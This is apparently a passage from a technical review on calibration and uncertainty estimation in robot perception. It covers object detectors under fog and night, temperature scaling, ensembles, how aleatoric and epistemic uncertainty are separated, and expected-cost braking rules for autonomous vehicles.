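Neither version includes pedestrians the detector drew no box around, because without a box there is no confidence score. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes measures that count every missed object as a detection with zero confidence, but most studies still report precision-based ECE.

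Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, show how much this omission matters. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. YOLO detectors find and label objects in one step, Faster R-CNN does this in two, and DETR uses a transformer. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found.

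| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | Pedestrian recall, clear | Pedestrian recall, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.4% | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0% | 1.4% | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 25.6% | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 57.9% | 55% | 31% |

All three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night by the usual measure, but the share of pedestrians they found fell by a third or more. YOLOv8n drew far fewer boxes at night, though the ones it drew were about as trustworthy as before. Its precision on pedestrians rose from 69% to 73%. Its recall on buses fell from 49% to 9%.

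Some of this drop may come from the change of dataset. But the fog images also came from ACDC, and the YOLO detectors' overall detection score on them was almost the same as in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

The ECE figures also depend on which boxes researchers include. Suppose a detector outputs 9,000 boxes at 1% confidence, of which 1% are correct, and 1,000 high-confidence boxes whose confidence differs from their accuracy by 15 points. The ECE is only 1.5%, because the low-confidence boxes make up most of the average. Similar caution applies to DETR's very high figures. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) shows that such networks learn to output one well-calibrated box per object and push the confidence of the rest towards zero, and that scoring the whole set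 gives a heavily biased result. It recommends measuring calibration once per real object. This DETR was also a weak detector in daylight, with an overall score of 0.28 against 0.60 to 0.68 for the YOLO models.

Taylor and colleagues avoided the change of dataset by taking both clear-day and night images from BDD100K. They chose a confidence threshold at which a YOLOv8x detector would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28–36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds, chosen separately for each night condition, brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

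A change of location can have a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on driving images from nuImages and tested it on others from BDD100K. Only 13% of the boxes it reported were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

### Temperature scaling, and networks that are too cautious

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened the penalty on large weights.

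They traced this to the training loss. Once a network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the likelihood it assigned to the correct labels also fell.

Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the earlier scores of 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for signpost become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities go from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. The chosen label never changes. Engineers pick the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable, which takes a fraction of a second.

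For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut a 161-layer network's ECE from 6.3% to 2.0%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out set.

Those results don't hold for some newer networks, which err in the other direction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the recent ones were underconfident, meaning their accuracy was higher than their stated confidence. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer.

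Hekler and colleagues suggest that an underconfident network can be safer in medicine. For a robot, underconfidence also has a drawback, since a car that brakes whenever confidence falls below 90% would brake needlessly with such a network.

### Corrupted images

Engineers fit the temperature on images like those used in training. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested calibration on degraded images by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE over the 80 corrupted versions.

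| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout in last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
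| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling helped, but a fixed temperature cannot adjust to blur that was absent when engineers chose it. The members of an ensemble can disagree more about a blurred image, which spreads their averaged prediction across more classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because they are bigger, and found that doubling the width of a single network did not produce the same gain.

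The ranking of methods varied by dataset. Variational inference did best on corrupted handwritten digits, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Dropout had the lowest expected calibration error on corrupted advertising data, where ensembles ranked in the middle.

Hekler and colleagues repeated the corruption test with older and newer networks. The older designs became more overconfident, as in 2019. The recent ones had been underconfident on clean images, so their ECE fell as corruption lowered their accuracy towards their stated confidence. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse. It had raised the confidence of a network called EVA to match its accuracy on clean images, and at the strongest corruption this left its ECE 3.4 points higher than with no correction. The uncorrected network's good calibration is partly luck, since it depends on two errors of similar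 size cancelling out.

### Which methods lead now

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or camera traps in new places. The best calibration came from fine-tuning a large pretrained vision model for the task and averaging several such networks. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift than scaling the average, but worse calibration on familiar images. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, and a temperature fitted afterwards to familiar images partly undoes this.

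For a single network, the most effective step was adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a method designed for shift. The same addition often made ensembles worse. For networks with no correction after training, two changes to the training loss that discourage extreme confidence halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on two of the eight tasks.

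None of the eight tasks involved driving, and results for one kind of image may not carry over to another. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four medical datasets, regardless of generation, unlike on ImageNet. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a pretrained model that matches images to text descriptions had an average ECE of 4.4% over ten datasets without further training. Its ECE ranged from 1.6% on everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images.

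Of these shifts, heavy cloud in satellite images is perhaps the most similar to fog on a road. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one pretrained model's ECE under heavy cloud was still 40% after temperature scaling. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which SNGP also does, roughly halved the overconfidence while keeping accuracy similar.

For detectors, simple corrections after training have worked better than more elaborate changes to training. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kuzucu and colleagues, in which isotonic regression gave a calibration error on everyday photographs more than 7 points lower than that of Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the observed share of correct answers at similar confidences, without reversing the order of any two. According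 to Taylor and colleagues, the same study found that isotonic regression cut the position-aware calibration error on artificially foggy street scenes from 18.5% to 10.0%. The boxes were still placed less accurately in fog than in clear air, because correcting confidences does not move the boxes.

*Query2Uncertainty* makes the correction depend on the input. It measures how closely the features of each detected object resemble those of correctly detected training objects, then adjusts the temperature and predicted variances accordingly. It outperformed standard corrections with both a camera and a lidar detector, on both familiar and shifted data. This is the most promising approach for road weather, but it still adjusts only the boxes the detector outputs.

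### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar inputs

A robot's confidence needs different properties for different uses. To weigh the chance of a collision, the robot needs calibrated probabilities. To send its most doubtful 5% of images to a person, it only needs errors to have lower confidence than correct answers. It may also use confidence to recognise an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike anything in its training data. Good results on one of these uses are weak evidence about the others.

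Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. If 80% of the objects on a road are cars, a classifier that labels every object a car with 80% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank its answers perfectly. If it gives every correct answer 60% confidence and every wrong answer 55%, a threshold at 57% separates them without error. Its calibration is poor because the answers given 60% are always right and those given 55% are always wrong.

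Real systems show milder versions of the same split. The 3D models that Deng and colleagues audited ranked their errors reasonably well but underestimated how large the errors were. In *RiO-DETRv2* (2026), a change to a detector that draws rotated boxes lowered its ECE from about 5.6% to 5.2% but left the ranking of its predictions almost unchanged. The change would therefore barely help an engineer who only wanted to pick out the worst boxes.

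Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different ability from being well calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg rate single-pass methods such as DDU among the best at recognising them. But the density that DDU measures is not a probability of being right, so a robot cannot multiply it by the harm of a collision to get an expected harm. Ovadia and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling gave the most spread-out predictions of any method they tested on pictures of house numbers, but ensembles were better calibrated on badly corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

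Calibration on familiar classes does not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. Most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues trained on handwritten digits assigned high confidence to their predictions on pictures of letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so calibrated confidence in any digit would be zero, but a softmax over ten labels always gives its top label at least 10%. A test set that contains only the training classes cannot reveal this problem, even if the ECE is low.

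## Whether the two estimates measure different things

A robot that can tell noise from ignorance can respond differently to each. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that fails to recognise the objects in two photographs. The first object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, so a person may be able to name it. Something blocks the view of the second object, so a person would do no better, and the robot should take a new picture.

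The robot would choose by comparing its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, but both are usually computed from the same few outputs, and the formulas do not guarantee that each estimate responds only to its own cause. Engineers can check this by changing one cause at a time. Removing training images gives the network less to learn from but leaves the test images as noisy as before, so only the epistemic estimate should rise. Randomizing some training labels makes the relation between images and labels noisier, so the aleatoric estimate should rise while the epistemic estimate stays about the same.

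The second prediction is only approximate. A network learns less from noisy labels, so a correct ignorance score should rise somewhat when labels get noisier. Similarly, in Verdoja and Kyrki's example, the average was known less precisely for the noisier set of values.

### Less data and wrong labels

Kendall and Gal ran the first half of this test in 2017 by training their depth network on a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D photographs. As the training set grew, the average ignorance score fell by more than half, while the noise score hardly changed. On indoor photographs, which differ greatly from Make3D's outdoor scenes, only the ignorance score rose. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) reported a similar success on an artificial curve with most of its noise in the middle of the training range.

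Later tests were less encouraging. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) extended Kendall and Gal's method from dropout to ensembles and other ways of sampling networks. They trained the networks on a curve whose noise grew with the input, using inputs from 0 to 10, and tested them on inputs up to 15. Beyond 10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate stayed flat although the true noise kept growing. Dropout's epistemic estimate was too high inside the training range.

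They also trained networks to recognise facial expressions, using photographs each labelled by ten people. On the five most ambiguous faces, Flipout, a form of variational inference, gave epistemic uncertainty scores of zero. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best overall.

In the 2026 version of their paper, de Jong and colleagues ran both halves of the test by training networks on 1% to 100% of the data and, separately, giving random labels to 0% to 100% of the training examples. For each series, they correlated the average scores with the network's error rate. Ideally, each score has a correlation of 1 when its own cause varies and 0 when the other cause varies. The table shows the size of these correlations for an ensemble trained on ImageNet and scored with the entropy split.

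| What varied | Ignorance score | Noise score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.97 (ideal 1) | 0.95 (ideal 0) |
| Share of random labels | 0.02 (ideal 0) | 1.00 (ideal 1) |

The ignorance score passes both parts of the test. The noise score responds almost as strongly to the amount of training data as it does to noise. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, but in most of Wimmer and colleagues' experiments it fell. The difference is probably because De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on smaller sets, which lets a network memorise its few examples and become overconfident.

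De Jong and colleagues summarise the four correlations by averaging their distances from the ideal values, so zero is perfect. Using total uncertainty for both scores, with no split, would give about 0.5, since total uncertainty responds to both causes. Averaged over four small datasets, the entropy split scored between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the networks were sampled. The other split they tested, based on Kendall and Gal's noisy classifier scores, averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, which is no better than having no split. Flipout did best with the entropy split, despite its zeros in 2022, but the two studies set it up differently. All of these figures describe averages over a dataset, and good averages do not guarantee that the scores are right for any single image a robot sees.

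Pretraining makes the two estimates harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the result was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. The copies' estimates of epistemic uncertainty were very low, probably because the copies started from the same weights and remained similar. Toure and Stephens (2026) independently found the same effect in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. This creates a trade-off for robot makers, because fine-tuned pretrained networks gave the best calibration in the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues.

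### High on the same images

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the rank correlation between the two scores across images. This is 1 if both scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce both scores, including ensembles, dropout, SNGP and evidential networks. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

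De Jong and colleagues object that such correlations do not prove the estimates wrong, because accurate estimates will rise together whenever the two uncertainties do. In a driving dataset from California, for example, foggy images are both noisy and rare, so accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would both be high for them.

Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks know less about such images, and some correlation is unavoidable. To estimate how much, they compared the disagreement among human labellers with the models' ignorance scores and found a correlation of at most 0.45, well below 0.78. But this estimate relies on the same kind of ignorance score that is in doubt. If those scores are inaccurate, the unavoidable correlation could be higher or lower than 0.45.

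### Ignorance scores that shrink as networks grow

A disagreement score can also fall without the networks learning anything. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) explains this with groups of networks. In the earlier example of a strange object, half of the networks output 99% for "pedestrian" and half output 1%, so the mutual information was 0.637 nats. If engineers average many such networks in random pairs and treat each pair as one model, half of the pairs output 50%, and the mutual information drops to 0.319 nats. With groups of 16, it drops to about 0.03 nats.

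The overall prediction is still 50%, and the total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats. The entropy split now classifies almost all of that uncertainty as data noise, because averaging within each group has removed the disagreement there from the calculation.

Kirsch suspects that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over its many units. In a test on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed the same. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations may fit this result, but splitting large trained networks into smaller ones recovered some of the missing disagreement. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), Fellaji and Pennerath also found a "hole" in the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks, and warned that it harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

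For a robot, the collapse mainly makes fixed thresholds unreliable. An alarm set at 0.3 nats would go off for the strange object with single networks, only just go off with pairs, and not go off with groups of 16. The ranking of inputs can be less affected. In Kirsch's digit test, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap between the average scores shrank. However, explicit groups of CIFAR-10 networks slowly got worse at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar.

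*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance. It tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images, in which four or five specialists had outlined each structure. In every combination that included a separate method for estimating ignorance, the average ignorance score was less than a fifth of the noise score. Adding the two scores gave almost the same result as using the noise score alone, and multiplying the ignorance score by a constant first did not help.

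Christensen and colleagues then compared the scores on practical tasks. In theory, the noise score should be better at predicting where specialists disagree, and the ignorance score should be better at recognising degraded images or images from a different camera. This was true for most combinations of noise and ignorance methods, and five-network ensembles did best. But when the ignorance method was one that needs less computation, how well it recognised unfamiliar images still depended on the noise method it was paired with, which suggests that the two scores still partly measured the same thing.

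These were small, cropped medical images, so the ranking may not hold for road scenes. An earlier study used road scenes, but it simulated noise by flipping labels at random. Christensen and colleagues consider random flips a poor imitation of real ambiguity, because a simple hand-written rule could model them perfectly.

### A benchmark with known answers

All of these experiments judge the scores indirectly, because nobody knows the true noise and ignorance for a real photograph. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues built data for which both are known. The paper first defines what a correct score should measure.

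*Posterior risk* is the loss to expect from the network in use, averaged over every true relation that is still plausible given the training data. For squared error it has three parts:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible answers + (prediction − mean of the plausible answers)².

Each "plausible answer" here is the average outcome for the input under one plausible relation. The first part is data noise, and the other two together are ignorance. Wizgall and colleagues call the last part the *deployment gap*.

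Suppose that, given the training data, the plausible answers for the distance to a wall average 20 metres with a variance of 1 square metre, and that the noise variance is 2 square metres. A prediction of 23 metres then has a posterior risk of 2 + 1 + (23 − 20)² = 12 square metres, of which 10 is due to ignorance. Now suppose this prediction is the average of an ensemble of five networks, which predict 22.8, 22.9, 23.0, 23.1 and 23.2 metres. The variance of these predictions is 0.02 square metres, so the ensemble's estimate of its ignorance is 0.02 instead of 10.

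The spread measures only how much the five networks' predictions differ, so it misses the deployment gap. It also misses the bias in Alamri and colleagues' decomposition, such as the error that would result if all five networks were too small for the task.

This definition of ignorance averages the network's error over the plausible relations. Measuring the error against only the one true relation would be simpler, but a network that guessed correctly in a region without training data would then have zero ignorance, even though nothing in the data could show that the guess was right.

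To compute posterior risk, Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and bicycle hire, and replaced the target values. They drew a random function from a known family, evaluated it at the training inputs and added noise of a known size. Because they knew the family, they could use Bayes' rule to infer which functions were still plausible given the training data. They used Gaussian processes, small neural networks and sums of regression trees, which produce sudden jumps. Combining the datasets and function families with four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each ten times.

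They tested 17 methods, including linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. The average rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. The two methods that came closest on both were VLGP, which is based on Gaussian processes, and a version of the single-pass method SNGP that also estimates how noise varies with the input. An evidential network was among the two worst, despite the early success on an artificial curve. The ranking changed little across datasets and families of functions, although methods did better on functions from a family like their own.

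Every method's ignorance score tracked the variance of the plausible answers more closely than it tracked the full ignorance, which includes the deployment gap. Most of the methods are designed to estimate only that variance, so a score can be accurate and still not reflect a large error that the plausible answers share.

The benchmark also gives a better way to judge correlated scores, because the correlation between the true values is known. The true noise and the true variance of the plausible answers had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the ensemble's two scores, 0.50 for dropout's and 0.57 for the evidential network's. By this standard, the scores are much less mixed than the figures of 0.78 and above suggested. The task may explain part of the difference, because a regression network has separate outputs for its estimate and its noise, while a classifier's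 two scores both come from the same label probabilities. However, if the target for ignorance includes the deployment gap, most methods' scores are clearly more correlated than the true values, by 0.10 for the ensemble and 0.24 for dropout.

These results are for regression on tabular data, not images, and the neural networks were small. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a score, so a method could rank every input correctly and still give scores a tenth as large as the true epistemic uncertainty. The benchmark is good evidence about what ensemble spread omits, but it doesn't show which method a robot maker should use with a camera.

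### Training the two scores separately

One averaged prediction cannot show whether uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance, as the examples of the fog and the strange object showed. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) therefore train the two uncertainty scores through separate paths in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*.

A pretrained network with fixed weights turns the input into features, and two small networks each receive a different part of those features. The first estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning to predict how much human labellers disagree. If three of five people choose one label and two choose another, its target is the entropy of a 60/40 split, or 0.67 nats. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty by learning to predict how large the model's errors will be. Training either small network does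 not change the weights of the other.

On five text datasets, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods, including ensembles and dropout. The low correlation is partly due to a penalty that directly discourages it. Without the penalty, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.23 on the one dataset where Mukherjee and colleagues report this test in detail, so most of the reduction comes from the separate paths.

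A low correlation between the two scores is weak evidence that they measure different things, since two random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare each score with what it should measure. On the same dataset, the noise score had a correlation of 0.74 with human disagreement, against 0.41 for an ensemble, but it had been trained to predict that disagreement. The ignorance score predicted errors only slightly better than the ensemble's score, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.28. Its advantage was clearer on ambiguous questions in another dataset, where standard scores were barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

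A model makes errors when labels are random as well as when it lacks knowledge, so the ignorance path, which learns from errors, could learn to predict noise. Its output is also unconstrained on unfamiliar inputs, like a learned variance. DEUP, the other of the two worst methods in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, also trains a model to predict errors.

One of Mukherjee and colleagues' own results also raises doubts. They sorted 500 questions into four groups by whether the noise and ignorance scores were high or low. The model answered 83% correctly when noise was high and ignorance was low, but only 76% when both were low, even though ambiguous questions should be harder to answer. For robot vision, the method would also need several people to label each training image, and nobody has yet shown that it works on driving images.

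### Whether an alarm needs a clean split

Engineers who only want an alarm for unfamiliar inputs could reply that separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not matter as long as the alarm works. Mucsányi and colleagues' results support this view. They tested how well each method could tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted ones. The best method measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training classes, and it was the only one trained on corruptions of this strength. The scores used for epistemic uncertainty in the splitting formulas were often not the best choice.

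But success on one kind of unfamiliar input may not carry over to another. The winning method lost its advantage when the corruption became one step stronger. DDU came last with 0.675, although Gillis and Trappenberg rated it highly.

Wizgall and colleagues found the same problem with wine. They trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wines and used the ignorance scores to pick out red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from white wines, and in this test the methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The ensemble did best, with a score of 0.67. VLGP and SNGP scored 0.53 and 0.55, even though they estimated true ignorance about white wine much more accurately than the ensemble did. A classifier trained to separate these wines scored 0.95, so the measurements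 contained information that the ignorance scores did not capture.

Wizgall and colleagues cite two papers that explain why. Yucen Li and others argued in 2025 that a classifier's uncertainty does not generally determine whether an input is unfamiliar. Paplhám and others showed in 2026 that ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty is generally not the best way to detect unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could therefore be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and success at detecting them is weak evidence that a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

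So the reply is right about alarms. A robot that slows down whenever its alarm sounds can use any uncertainty score that engineers have tested in the conditions the robot will meet. It needs separate aleatoric and epistemic scores only when the cause of the uncertainty affects what it should do, as in de Jong and colleagues' example of choosing between asking a person and taking a new picture. Before relying on the scores for that choice, engineers would have to show that an unfamiliar object raises the epistemic score and that a blocked view does not.

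## When acting on confidence is rational

An unsure robot can take another picture, ask a person, or brake. McAllister and colleagues argued early on for basing such decisions on uncertainty. They pointed out that even if each part of a car's software meets its own error limit, the errors can add up to a disaster. Every stage should therefore pass on probabilities, and the planner should choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

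In their example of an oncoming car that may turn, a planner that received both probabilities for the indicator computed a 39% chance of a turn, while one that received only the more likely answer computed 5%. To decide whether to brake, the planner also needs the chance that a turn leads to a collision. Suppose this is 1% if the robot car keeps its speed, because most drivers wait for a gap. The probability of a collision is then 0.39% for the first planner and 0.05% for the second.

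### The braking rule

Let p be the probability of a collision if the robot drives on, C_hit the cost of that collision, and C_brake the cost of braking for nothing. Assume that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when it was necessary. Then

expected cost of driving on = p × C_hit,

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_brake.

Braking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit).

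If unnecessary braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, the robot should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. At a probability of 0.0039, the expected loss is 3.9 for driving on and 0.996 for braking, so the robot should brake. At 0.0005, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.9995, so it should drive on. The planner that did not receive the uncertainty about the indicator therefore drives on where the other planner brakes.

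Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a general result that supports passing probabilities to the planner. An agent that knows the true probabilities of the possible situations given the image needs nothing else from the image to minimize its average loss. A planner that receives only the most likely label may need more information to do so.

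The crash McAllister and colleagues describe was hypothetical, and their argument has four premises. The probability has to be accurate in the conditions the robot faces, and it has to concern something that could cause harm. The robot also needs a safer fallback, and the fallback's drawbacks must be smaller than the harm it avoids.

### A small error near the threshold

Suppose a detector outputs a collision probability of 0.0005 on a snowy road where the true probability is 0.005. The robot drives on, with an expected loss of 5, when braking would have had an expected loss of 0.995. The calibration error here is only 0.45 percentage points. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network still had an average error of 1.3 points after temperature scaling, which is considered a good result.

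A large calibration error might do no harm if it doesn't change the robot's action. If a detector reports 90% confidence when the true probability is 80%, it is off by ten points, but the robot would brake at either value. Expected calibration error still gives this error far more weight than a much smaller one that causes crashes.

The small error is also hard to detect. If the detector gives each of 1,000 snowy scenes a 0.0005 probability of danger, the expected number of dangerous scenes is 0.5 if that estimate is right and 5 if the true probability is 0.005. Engineers would need thousands of labelled scenes from such roads to tell the difference reliably.

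Perfect calibration would not be enough either, because a calibrated predictor's output may contain little information. Simeone proves that acting on a calibrated predictor gives the best average result available to an agent that sees only that output. Suppose the true probability is 0.005 in one scene out of ten and zero in the other nine. A detector that reports 0.0005 for every scene is perfectly calibrated, and the robot always drives on, at an average loss of 0.5 per scene. If the detector recognised the dangerous scenes, the robot would brake only in those, and the average loss would be about 0.1.

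McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that approximate Bayesian methods can underestimate uncertainty and that the model itself may be wrong. They also cited the result that a rational agent must hold Bayesian beliefs, but such beliefs can still be inaccurate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that an action is "Bayes optimal" if it has the lowest expected loss according to the agent's own beliefs, however poorly those match reality. In Sansoni and Tosetti's example from mapping, a robot may mistake a new place for one it has already visited and then become overconfident about a wrong position.

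*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that an overconfident model can lead a robot into collisions on a path that looked safe, while an underconfident one can stop it from making progress.

### Confidence in a label and risk of harm

In the braking rule, p is the probability of harm, whereas a detector's confidence is usually the probability that its label is correct. If a detector assigns a 99% probability to a person stepping off the kerb, the robot should brake because the confidence is high. The common rule "slow down when confidence is low" therefore does not follow from the expected-cost argument.

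Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, measured how much the two quantities can differ. They worked with a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A server used a vision-language model, which interprets images in words, to identify objects and passable floor. A separate program then computed the area each robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds and blocked any command that might take a robot into an obstacle, into the other robot or off the passable floor.

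For each decision cycle, Dwedar and colleagues compared a risk score with the lowest detection confidence and with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, and distance explained 36.8%.

Risk was also higher when confidence was higher, the opposite of what one might expect. The vision-language model recognised people with an average confidence of 0.87, at an average distance of 0.91 metres. Cabinets at about the same distance had an average confidence of 0.61. If the robots had kept a smaller distance from objects recognised with higher confidence, they would have left the least room around people.

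In another test, the camera robot faced a stairwell for 361 cycles. There was no obstacle, so the obstacle check passed every time, and only the check for passable floor stopped the robot. Detection confidence could not have helped, because there was no object to detect. It also cannot help when a detector misses a pedestrian.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. They come from 65 seconds of operation in one laboratory, at 30 cycles a second. The paper allows about 1.2 seconds for a full decision, so many neighbouring cycles probably contain nearly the same information. The risk score may also be calculated partly from distance, which would guarantee that distance explains much of it. The result for people and cabinets does not depend on the risk score and is enough to show that confidence in a label is a poor substitute for an estimate of danger.

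### A fallback that works in time

Simeone describes a "safe" action as one whose outcome the agent can guarantee in every situation compatible with what it has observed. A slow indoor robot often has a safe action. Dwedar and colleagues' robots, for example, moved at an average of 0.09 metres per second and could stand still. Stopping a car on a motorway carries no such guarantee, because the driver behind may not react in time, and a small aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

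Braking must also start early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 29 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, braking reduces the speed of the impact but does not prevent it. If braking prevents only a share r of collisions, the threshold becomes

p > C_brake / (C_brake + r × C_hit).

When r is one half, the threshold doubles to about 0.002, because braking late is less useful and needs a higher probability to justify it.

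A robot can also become confident too late. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a rainy night in which confidence rose, fell, and was only about 0.05 when the car reached its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. The study required 0.75 at that point. A planner that ignored everything below that level would have missed its last chance to stop. But a calibrated 5% chance of a collision would have been fifty times the threshold in the braking rule.

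A robot usually has options besides driving on and braking hard. Suppose it can also slow down, which prevents four out of five collisions but incurs a loss of 0.2 if the path is clear.

| Action | Cost if the path is clear | Average cost if it is not | Expected cost at p = 0.0005 | Expected cost at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 200 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
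| Brake | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The detector on the snowy road outputs a probability of 0.0005, so the robot now slows down. The true probability is 0.005, which makes the expected loss 1.20. That is close to the best possible 0.995 and far below the 5 it would be without the option to slow down. A partial fallback that adds little loss of its own can prevent much of the harm that a wrong probability would otherwise cause.

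### What caution costs

With a threshold of 0.001, most of a robot's stops will be needless even if its probabilities are perfect. Suppose it meets 1,000 scenes with a collision probability of 0.002 and brakes in all of them. On average, its passengers will sit through 998 needless stops, or 499 for every stop that prevents a collision. Braking is still the right choice, because the two collisions prevented would have done as much harm as 2,000 needless stops.

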